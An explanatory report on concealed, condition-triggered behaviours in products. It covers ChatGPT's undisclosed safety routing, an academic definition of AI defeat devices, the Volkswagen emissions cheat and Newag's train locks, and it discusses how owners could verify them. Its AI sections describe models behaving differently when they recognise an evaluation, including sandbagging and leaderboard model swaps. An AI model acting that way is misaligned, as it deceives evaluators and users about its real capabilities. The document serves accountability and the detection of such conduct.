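# Hidden Vendor Behaviours in AI Products and How Owners Could Verify Them

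## What is a hidden vendor behaviour, and where in an AI product can it sit?

In September 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began testing a system that sends some messages to a different AI model from the one the user has picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on the weblog of Willison (2025), a programmer, that when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may send a single message to a model meant to treat it with extra care. Users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only to people who asked. A subscriber writing in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, found one other sign of the switch, a small icon on the desktop version that revealed it when hovered over, but the phone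 app showed nothing.

A hidden vendor behaviour is a concealed response that a product's maker built in or knowingly left in, and that occurs only under certain conditions. It has three parts. The trigger is the condition that switches the behaviour on, such as a place, a date, a word or a kind of request. In ChatGPT's case, it is an emotional message. The changed response is what the product then does differently, which can be as slight as another model writing the reply or as drastic as a machine refusing to start. Concealment means that the maker doesn't notify the owner when the change happens. ChatGPT's concealment was partial, because a user who knew where to look could find out.

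### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

Vehicle-emissions law has long had a term for one mechanism of this kind. A defeat device recognises a test, or conditions typical of one, and changes the product's behaviour accordingly. Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions when it recognised a laboratory test, made the term widely known. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies it to AI models and gives it three elements:

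- The discriminator is a measurable property of the input, written π, that occurs more often in an evaluation than in ordinary use, or less often. A multiple-choice format could serve, or a technical marker attached to the request.
- The swap is a systematic difference between the model's outputs with π and without it, where neither the model nor its operator has declared π as a switch.
- The gap is the advantage gained. On the test's stated pass criterion φ, the model does better on average under evaluation than in deployment: E_eval(φ) − E_deploy(φ) ≥ Δ > 0.

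In one of Ferrara's examples, from April 2025, Meta entered a chat model, Llama-4 Maverick Experimental, on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparison. The model briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick.

Ferrara also distinguishes the criterion a test states from the one its designers intended, because a defeat device meets the stated criterion but defeats its purpose. The distinction matters most for sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. The low score creates a favourable gap if the stated criterion is read as "safe enough to release", even though a low score looks unfavourable at first.

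The two definitions overlap but don't match. A defeat device has to recognise a test. A machine that locks itself after an independent workshop repairs it involves no test, but the lock is still a hidden vendor behaviour if the maker built it in and didn't disclose it. Ferrara's definition is wider in another respect, because it leaves out intention. Of the thirty documented cases that Ferrara plots, eleven are engineered, meaning that somebody introduced the mechanism, and nineteen are emergent, meaning that training produced it without anyone installing it. Ferrara calls the collection indicative, so the proportion probably reflects what researchers have studied more than what is on sale. An emergent case becomes a hidden vendor behaviour only if the vendor learns of it and leaves it in without telling buyers.

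### The path of one request

Suppose someone opens a chatbot's phone app and types, "My father died last week, please help me write to his bank." The vendor can insert a condition at several places between that message and the reply. Vendors arrange these places in different orders and publish little about the arrangement. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article about OpenAI's GPT-5, listed the router and system architectures among what OpenAI had not disclosed.

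The app can attach the time, the language and its own version number to the message, and any of these can trigger a hidden behaviour. It also controls how much the user sees of what happens later, and the data it receives may contain more than it displays. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined the data behind 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and found a field naming the model that had actually answered, in some cases an undocumented one called gpt-5-chat-safety. GPT-5 answered a plain request to condense the previous reply, but the safety model answered a very similar request that included a compliment and the chatbot's pet name. Lex is an anonymous user, and 48 exchanges cannot establish what triggers the switch in general. The field is firmer evidence than Lex's account of OpenAI's motives.

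A server then checks the account. (For a device or an installed program, a licence server confirms that the copy may run.) Here the trigger can be the user's standing with the vendor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a switch to "mini" versions of the models once a user reaches the usage limit. With its later Astra model, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts that it rates as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The vendor can also cut off access at this point. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records a suspension of access to those two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive.

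The vendor or operator also places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and users usually do not see them. One sentence in the system prompt is enough to create a condition, such as recommending a counsellor whenever somebody mentions a death. Vendors also use system prompts to fix problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests and safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that these models answered some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai service. The update did not change the models themselves, so a company that uses them without that prompt would presumably not get the fix.

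A classifier is a program, often an AI model itself, that sorts text into categories. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for the development of frontier AI models, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. What happens to a flagged request depends on how it arrived. In Anthropic's apps, a less powerful model answers and the user gets a notice. If the request comes from another company's software through the programming interface, or API, Anthropic by default blocks it and returns a reason. Some classifiers work on the model's internal activity instead of on text, and OpenAI added classifiers of this type to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

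The router picks the model that will answer. Fortune (2025) reported that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, when it was several models joined by a router. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit wording such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand, so the conditions for choosing each model could change from month to month. The letter to the bank might go to the fast model because it is simple, or to a different model because it mentions a death. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes redirecting the parts of conversations that show acute distress, even when the user has selected a non-reasoning model.

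The chosen model then produces the reply using its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds. A condition in the weights does not appear as a line of code, because training spreads it over many numbers. A backdoor is a trigger and response trained into the weights in this way, leaving the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Products with the same weights can still differ. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with additional safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has the same weights, for a small number of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

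A vendor can use the update channel to change every step a message passes through, although the channel is not itself one of those steps. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while users of its coding tool Codex and of ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version. The two versions share a name, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes them by month. A year earlier, consumer accounts lost OpenAI's older models as soon as they received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). OpenAI soon restored one of them, GPT-4o, for paying users.

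### What each kind of owner can see

The owner is the person or organisation that relies on the product, and how much they can see depends on what they hold. A device holder has a physical product and its firmware, the stored software that runs the hardware. A weight holder has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on computers they choose. A subscriber uses a model that stays on the vendor's machines.

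| Place | Device holder | Weight holder | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or firmware | The code, unless the maker has locked it | All of it, since the holder chooses the software | The app and the data it receives |
| System prompt | Any text stored on the device | All of it, since the holder writes it | Usually nothing |
| Classifier | Any that runs on the device | Only those the holder adds | A notice, if the vendor sends one |
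| Router | Any that runs on the device | Only one the holder adds | The model name that the vendor shows |
| Weights | A copy, if the model runs on the device and the maker has not encrypted it | Every number | Nothing |
| Update channel | Version numbers, and sometimes the new files | Each new download, which the holder can decline | Release notes and changes in the answers |
| Account or licence server | The device's contact with it, but not the rule it applies | Normally none after the download | The effect on the account |

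A weight holder avoids most of the places where a vendor could intervene, but the one that remains is the hardest to inspect. A subscriber is exposed to many of these places and can see little beyond the app. The same person can be in two positions at once. For example, someone who uses a chatbot on a phone holds the device and can study the app, but is only a subscriber to the model behind it.

### Bugs, open restrictions and small print

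A bug is a fault that the maker did not intend, but it becomes a hidden vendor behaviour once the maker has found it, left it in and not disclosed it. From outside, the two can look exactly the same. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reported that support staff had attributed the switching to a test of safety routing. The subscriber still suspected a fault that OpenAI had not noticed. A participant in the thread about GPT-4o was sure that the switching was meant to save computing resources. All three explanations fit a user's observation that another model has answered. Choosing between them requires evidence of what the vendor intended or knew, which the model's answers seldom provide.

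Ferrara meets a similar difficulty with distribution shift, the tendency of a model to do worse on inputs unlike its training data. Ferrara excludes it from the class of defeat devices, arguing that the drop in performance does not depend on any property of the input. But the three formal conditions, read literally, seem to include it, because being unlike the training data is itself a property that can separate test from use and that goes together with worse answers. Excluding it requires the further judgement that this property is not working as a switch.

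Disclosed restrictions are easier to distinguish from hidden behaviours because the user learns of both the trigger and the changed response. For example, Fable 5 displays a notice when another model has answered. If the monitor on OpenAI's Astra pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Ferrara likewise excludes what the paper calls an honest safety filter, which refuses openly.

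Some behaviour is only partly hidden, because the vendor has described it in a document but the product does not show users when it happens. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that OpenAI had announced its routing in a blog post before the complaints began. The post referred to acute stress, while Turley's later statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic, and heise found it unclear how sensitive a message had to be. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that users could not turn the switching off and could not readily tell when it happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's system card, which runs to 319 pages by Bike4Mind's count, at first described a safeguard on Fable 5 that weakened some answers without notifying the user.

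Under Ferrara's test, a behaviour whose trigger the vendor has declared in such a document is probably not a defeat device. It is still a hidden vendor behaviour, because that definition depends on what the owner learns when the response changes. This standard is more useful to somebody who relies on the answers. The person writing to the bank has almost certainly not read a system card, and even a careful reader of one could not tell from it whether a safeguard had affected this letter.

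### Black-box and white-box access

Examiners of AI products distinguish two levels of access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. A subscriber has black-box access to the product as a whole. If the letter to the bank comes out oddly, the subscriber can rephrase the request and compare the results, but cannot easily tell whether the system prompt, the router or the weights caused the difference.

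White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Developers have this access to their own models. Anthropic used it on Mythos 5 to look for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) that did not show in the model's written output. Ferrara argues that comparing outputs can show which input features a discriminator depends on, but that only studying the internals can show what the discriminator is.

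Someone who downloads a model's weights also has white-box access, but only to those weights. For example, studying all of the released Llama-4 Maverick would not have revealed that visitors to LMArena had been rating a different model.

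## How did Volkswagen's software recognise an emissions test, and how was it found?

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to sell it in California it needs another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Both agencies rely on a laboratory test in which a driver follows a published schedule of speeds while the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that lets the wheels turn without the car moving. The main US schedule, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Because the schedule is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but carmakers also know in advance what the car will do during it.

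Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States just as the limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, were becoming much stricter. When it later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, the company admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the new limits and still attracted enough buyers. One difficulty was that feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) cites a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, against a required 120,000. If the engine ran with low NOx only in the laboratory, the car could pass the test and the filter would last longer.

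Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from software at Audi, a subsidiary. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn. At a meeting in November, a supervisor heard what the software was for, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

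### How the controller recognised a test

The engine control unit is the computer that runs the engine, and Bosch supplied the one in these cars. Contag and colleagues studied its firmware together with Bosch documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. They could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but the important parts matched the code. The evidence pointed to Bosch as the author of the code, with carmakers adjusting its behaviour by setting constants. The documents call the test-recognition function the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Its result is a single value, 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving, and the controller arrived at it in four steps:

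1. When the engine started, the controller checked the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the atmospheric pressure. If all were within set limits, the car began in test mode.
2. It measured the time since the car had first exceeded a certain speed, and the distance driven.
3. It compared the distance with pairs of stored curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that time on a particular test schedule.
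4. Once the car went outside a pair of curves, the controller ruled out the matching schedule for the rest of the drive. When it had ruled out every schedule, it switched to road mode.

Let d(s) be the distance driven by time s, and let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lower and upper curves for schedule i. At time t the car could still be in test mode only if at least one i satisfied Lᵢ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ Uᵢ(s) for every s up to t. Suppose a driver joins a motorway and covers 17.77 km in ten minutes. The FTP-75 takes about 31 minutes to reach that distance, so the controller would have ruled out that schedule well before then. Independently of the curves, test mode could also end based on the time since the driver had first pressed the accelerator beyond a threshold, or on the number of engine revolutions.

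The limits in the first step varied between versions of the software. In one version that Contag and colleagues examined, they ran from −50 to 140 °C, so almost any start qualified. *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation* (High Court of Justice, 2020), an English judgment in a claim by about 91,000 car owners and lessees, describes a narrower version that both sides accepted. In that version, the oil and the outside air had to be between roughly 18 and 32 °C, and the car had to be at an altitude below about 1,000 metres. A car started on a frosty morning would therefore stay in road mode for the whole drive.

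The software kept the car in test mode until something ruled out a test. This made sense for Volkswagen because it could lose its certificate if the software missed a laboratory test, while a car wrongly left in test mode on the road would only emit cleaner exhaust for a while. But test mode put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road.

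They solved this by having the car start in road mode and switch to test mode once the software recognised a test. To recognise tests more reliably, they made the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody steers during a dynamometer test. A supervisor approved the feature in about April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later added it to existing ones through software updates during maintenance. It told US regulators and customers that the 2014 update improved the cars.

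Contag and colleagues found a steering check in Passat firmware from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. The check applied to three of the ten stored profiles and ruled them out if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second. These three profiles were so loose that one matched ten known test schedules, and without the check it would presumably have matched a good deal of ordinary driving too.

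Audi used the same clue in some automatic gearboxes. In November 2016 the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that CARB had found gearbox software that kept to a shift programme with lower carbon dioxide emissions until the driver turned the wheel by more than about 15 degrees. This device was separate from the one for NOx.

### What changed between the two modes

In test mode the controller added a fixed correction to the quantity of fuel injected, but on the road it calculated the correction from engine speed. It could also recirculate more exhaust gas during a test. Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches firmware for pairs of curves matching known test schedules. Of the 924 firmware files it analysed successfully, 406 contained the recognition function, and 333 of those had at least one profile switched on. In 247 files the researchers confirmed that the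 function changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. The files came from tuning enthusiasts and from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, so the proportions do not describe Volkswagen's whole fleet.

For the larger 3.0-litre engines, Audi varied the injection of AdBlue, a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. Using less on the road allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller tank, which left more boot space. In the English case, Volkswagen's lawyers said the software had let engineers meet the European standard in time and "optimise for customer comfort" outside tests. The judge called this explanation "less than illuminating", but it is consistent with the American evidence about what Volkswagen gained.

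Much cruder methods also work. Between 1991 and 1995 General Motors made the fuel mixture in some Cadillacs richer whenever the air conditioning was on, because laboratories tested cars with it off. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X. After 1,600 seconds the controller purged the car's NOx trap less often, though the trap needs regular purging to work. Most emissions tests are over within half an hour, so a timer can work without detecting a test. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test.

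### How measurements on the road exposed the gap

European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted several times the permitted NOx. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked West Virginia University to test whether cars sold under the stricter US limits did better. According to slides by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

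For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three diesel cars, two rented and one borrowed from a private owner. They measured the exhaust with portable instruments while the cars were being driven. The five routes, all in California, covered a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road with a climb of about 1,000 metres. CARB's laboratory also tested two of the cars on the standard schedule. The limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

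| Car | NOx treatment | Laboratory result | Result on the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2.0 litres | NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B, 2.0 litres | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C, 3.0 litres | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The team did not name the makes, but the university later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Even at the bottom of its on-road range, car A emitted roughly 30 times as much as in the laboratory.

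Several innocent explanations do not fit. None of the cars showed fault codes. A cold engine normally emits more NOx, but the laboratory schedule includes a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, so emissions should have been lower on the road. The route through central Los Angeles resembled the official test, since it closely followed the streets on which the authorities had originally based the FTP-75. The instruments and passengers made the cars about a tenth heavier than in the official test, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

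Thompson and colleagues measured a large difference between laboratory and road emissions, but they did not determine its cause or draw any conclusion about cheating. They suggested that the cleaning of car A's particulate filter caused part of its excess emissions, and they limited their findings to the three cars. On a further drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B's emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

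Road tests are also harder to repeat than laboratory ones. The average speed on the motorway route was 78 km/h in light traffic and 42 km/h in the evening rush. Emissions at 15 times the limit stand out despite such variation, but emissions 20% over it might not. More driving helps, and a later study by the ICCT (2014) combined 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering over 6,400 km. The ICCT later published a seven-step procedure for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing vehicles. Its *Catching defeat devices* (2019) demonstrates the procedure on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

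### Sixteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen staff learned of the university's results around March 2014. The following month, members of an internal task force briefed a supervisor on the fines per car the company could face if regulators discovered the software. Supervisors then chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees gave several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical issues, and the company kept offering software and hardware "fixes" into 2015.

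CARB also wanted to know whether the 3.0-litre cars had the same problem. In a presentation on 24 March 2015, Audi employees told the agency that the cars did not, and CARB approved the new models for sale the next day based on that presentation.

Volkswagen changed its position because regulators warned that they might not certify its 2016 diesel models, which it could not sell without their approval. For a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that continued the concealment, but one employee disobeyed it and explained that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

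The EPA made its accusation public on 18 September. Its notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, listed steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the inputs the software used to recognise a test. Within days Volkswagen acknowledged that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide had the software, Scientific American reported.

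When the EPA accused Volkswagen on 2 November over some models with larger, 3.0-litre engines, the company publicly denied having installed forbidden software in them. On 19 November Audi representatives admitted to three undeclared devices and conceded that one was a defeat device. EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015) records that they also told the agency the problem covered every model year from 2009 to 2016. Audi made further admissions in 2016.

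Published code analysis later showed how the mechanism worked and how widely Volkswagen had used it, but it played no part in the university's original finding. The analysis was quick, with CurveDiff taking under two minutes per file on average. The program can find only devices that compare a drive with stored curves, so it would have missed Fiat's timer.

### What the law prohibits and what makers must declare

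Software that adjusts emission controls is common and often legitimate. US law calls each such function an auxiliary emission control device, meaning any element of design that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear to change how the emission controls operate. A manufacturer applying for a certificate must describe each one in detail and justify it.

An auxiliary device is a defeat device in US law if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law allows four exceptions:

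- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device applies only to emergency vehicles.

A function that weakens emission controls in cold weather can meet this definition even if it cannot recognise a test. The declaration also lets regulators ask about a function before they have caught it in operation. Volkswagen defeated the procedure by leaving the function out of its applications. Its supervisors knew that the EPA would have refused the certificates if they had declared it. A vendor willing to lie could defeat an equivalent declaration for AI products in the same way.

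EU law defines defeat devices very similarly in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, and Article 5(2) prohibits them with exceptions for engine protection, engine starting and conditions that the test covers. The declaration used to be much less detailed. The High Court notes that the EU application form treated exhaust gas recirculation as a yes-or-no entry. The EU introduced a duty to document auxiliary emission strategies in 2016.

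The exception for engine protection soon became the main point of dispute in Europe. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to a University of Michigan article, about 90% exceeded the legal limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. Most of the cars' makers did not deny having the devices and claimed that the exceptions covered them.

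The EU Court of Justice rejected the broad reading of the exception in December 2020, in a case that had begun with French prosecutors. It held that engine protection covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not gradual clogging and ageing, which result from normal use. In July 2022 the Court ruled on software that reduced exhaust recirculation outside a range of about 15 to 33 °C. It held that makers may use such a device only where strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to endanger people while driving. Even then, the exception does not apply if the device would have to operate for most of the year under normal conditions. Under these rulings, makers cannot justify a device on the grounds that it reduces wear on a particulate filter.

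### Penalties

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. Employees had deleted documents in the days before the company's admission, some after an in-house lawyer hinted that they should. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in a civil settlement, and to accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. The case covered about 590,000 cars sold in the United States.

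German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion and Audi €800 million in 2018 for failures of supervision. An Australian judge refused to approve an agreed fine of A$75 million and imposed A$125 million instead. For comparison, General Motors had paid $11 million over the Cadillacs and recalled the cars.

### Why the software worked for years, and where AI differs

Volkswagen sold cars with the device in the United States from model year 2009, and regulators did not learn of it until August 2015. The certification test was public and hardly varied, so engineers could store its outline as a few points on a curve. Regulators measured exhaust emissions but did not examine the code, and US rules required road tests for heavy vehicles but not for passenger cars. Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote the code analysis, concluded in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to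 Cheat Emissions Tests* that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

Measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary use exposed the device. The software switched modes when it detected a departure from the test schedule, and it had to do this on real roads for its maker to benefit. Similarly, if an AI model performs better on a benchmark than for its users, an examiner can compare the two, as long as the examiner's requests look like ordinary ones.

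The comparison is weaker in two respects. NOx is one measurable quantity with a legal limit, so the West Virginia team could show that a car emitted 15 times the limit without knowing anything about its software. Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no agreed unit or limit. To show that a model gives slightly worse legal advice under some condition, an examiner has to establish what the advice should have been and then separate the difference from the normal variation between answers.

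The other difference is that the code was stored in the car. Volkswagen could change it through an update, but each version remained in vehicles and repair-shop files, so Contag and colleagues could examine firmware from 2009 several years later. They could also identify the exact rule, such as 20 degrees of steering for more than a second. A vendor can replace a hosted AI model overnight and leave subscribers with no copy to examine, and even a saved copy of the weights would contain no such readable rule.

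## How did the owners of Polish trains find the locks in their software?

Volkswagen used software to deceive regulators, but the cars still ran normally for their drivers. In Poland, software stopped trains from moving, and a repair workshop had to find out why.

In 2016 Koleje Dolnośląskie (Lower Silesian Railways), a regional operator, bought eleven Impuls 45WE electric trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. These trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres, and by then their warranty had run out, so the operator invited bids for the work. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won with an offer of about $5.5 million for all eleven, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), an article on a Polish security news site. Newag had bid about $750,000 more. The journalist Michał Woźniak wrote on social media that the purchase contract explicitly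 allowed other workshops to maintain the trains.

SPS began work on the first train in early 2022. It took the train apart, sent the parts to their makers for checking, and reassembled it using Newag's manual of some 20,000 pages. Afterwards the train would not move. The cab display showed that it was ready, and the brakes released when the driver pushed the lever forward, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors. Neither the mechanics nor the electricians could find a fault.

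A second train failed in the same way after its overhaul. SPS then coupled a working train to one of the stranded trains to tow it, and the working train stopped too. The cause was still unknown when BadCyber published its article. A different workshop, in Szczecin, had the same trouble with an Impuls it had serviced. Newag refused to help SPS and said publicly that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual did not mention one.

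With six of its longest trains out of service, the operator had to cut its timetable. SPS owed more than $1,000 in contractual penalties for each day a train stood in the workshop. Someone at SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team that does well in hacking competitions. Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, who go by Redford, q3k and MrTick, took the job.

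### Comparing locked trains with working ones

The group needed a copy of the software in the train's main computer, but the manufacturer's tools could only load software onto the computer, not copy it off. SPS had bought two spare computers for experiments, and one stopped responding when the group loaded an older version of the software. The group eventually found a debugging interface, a connection that engineers use for testing, and used it to copy the computer's memory byte by byte.

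They then compared the memory of trains that ran with the memory of trains that did not. If two trains share a design, any stored value that differs between them could explain why only one is locked. Most differences are unrelated to the fault, and these trains had many because almost every one had its own software version and set of functions. Comparing more trains helps narrow them down, since a value that locks a train should be set in the locked trains and clear in the ones that run. The group found several values that fitted this pattern.

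Such a match is only a correlation, so the group tested the values by changing them. A computer removed from the train would run briefly on a desk before it detected that the rest of the train was missing. That was long enough to see whether it was ready to switch on the inverters.

Meanwhile, the operator was losing patience. It planned to end its contract with SPS and have Newag repair the stranded trains and overhaul the rest. Less than a day before the deadline, the group found a promising combination of values, but then their last working computer burnt out. They repaired it with parts from the other damaged one and took it to the workshop. The Impuls did not start at first because they had forgotten one value. It started at 8:42 a.m., 48 minutes before the operator's representatives were due, and SPS kept the contract.

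This was in August 2022, according to *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, a talk that Redford, q3k and MrTick gave at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany in December 2023. They had learned from the comparison which values to change, but not what had set those values. They spent several more months reading the code to find out.

### What the code contained

The computer uses a type of processor common in cars, and the group had to improve Ghidra, a free program for analysing software, to make it handle the code properly. The code contained none of the text that usually helps an analyst guess what each part does, but its numbers were more informative. They included 53.13845 and 17.99011, the latitude and longitude of a spot near the main railway station in Bydgoszcz, next to a site where Pesa, a rival manufacturer, builds and maintains trains.

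The code defined seven rectangles, most of them around workshops that could service an Impuls. A train was inside the first one if both of these conditions held:

- 53.13845 < latitude < 53.13882
- 17.99011 < longitude < 17.99837

This is a strip about 550 metres long and 40 metres wide. If a train spent at least ten days in one of the workshops, the computer would no longer let it run. One rectangle covered Newag's own workshop, but the lock worked there only if a separate test setting was also on. BadCyber presumes Newag used it to try out the function.

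Titterington (2024), in *Hacking a train*, a summary of the talk for the security company Kaspersky, reports that the lock found most often used a simpler rule and came on when a train had stood still for a certain number of days. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* gives the number as 21. A train in regular service hardly ever stands still for three weeks, but one undergoing a major overhaul may well. On its own, this rule could pass for a clumsy safety precaution, although a manufacturer would normally mention one in the manual. The rectangles are much harder to explain that way, because a train is no less safe to drive in a rival's yard.

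The software also checked serial numbers. If a workshop replaced a certain component, the computer detected the new number and blocked the train. One train was programmed to break down after a million kilometres, when the operator had to send it for overhaul.

Another train had a rule based on the date. On 21 November 2022 its computer reported a failed compressor, and the train would not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead wire. Mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. In the code, the group found that the computer reported this failure whenever three conditions held together:

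- the day of the month was 21 or later
- the month was 11 or later
- the year was 2021 or later

The train had been due for maintenance in November 2021. By chance it went in earlier, and it returned to service in January 2022, when the second condition failed because the month was 1. Comparing whole dates would have locked the train on its return, but the code compared the three numbers separately, so the lock came on ten months later. It switched off on 1 December, when the day of the month went back to 1, and came on again on 21 December. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits*, an article for the Polish news site OKO.press, that a train numbered 31WE-015 locks and unlocks itself on these dates every year.

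The group also found that anyone could undo the lock triggered by replaced parts by pressing a certain sequence of buttons in the cab and on the computer's screen. The manual did not describe this sequence. After the media reported that SPS had got an Impuls running, the trains received a software update that removed the sequence.

One train carried a box labelled as a converter between two kinds of data connection. The main computer sent the train's lock status to this box, which was connected to a mobile-phone modem. Everything else still worked when the box was removed. Presumably somebody could use it to learn remotely that a lock had come on, but BadCyber does not report that the group saw it send any messages.

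According to BadCyber, the group examined 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented functions of this sort in 24 of them. Titterington also reports 24 affected trains, but out of 30. Many of these trains came to the group because they had already broken down, so the proportion among all Impuls trains could be lower.

To unlock the trains, the group changed only stored settings, which the computer keeps in separate memory from the program. Changing the program would have required a new safety certification before the trains could legally carry passengers. BadCyber reported that the group's tool had repaired every locked train. But according to Woźniak's later account, where the lock depended on the date alone, as in 31WE-015, there was no setting to change, so the group left the train as it was.

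### Newag's account

Newag denies putting any locks in its trains. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, and it notified law enforcement. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that Newag also threatened to sue and demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service, claiming without giving evidence that hacking might have made them unsafe. In April 2024 its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function. The spokesperson also passed on an unattributed theory that SPS had hired hackers to get round its lack of technical documentation, and that their changes had made the trains "go crazy".

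The trains had stopped before SPS hired anyone, which counts against this theory. Even if SPS had damaged the software itself, that would not explain the same failures at workshops in other cities. Newag later weakened the theory further by stating, in its lawsuit against SPS and the group, that "no modified Software was installed" during the group's work.

Woźniak reports that CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, considered the group's findings trustworthy. The team had already told BadCyber that it had passed the matter to the relevant authorities.

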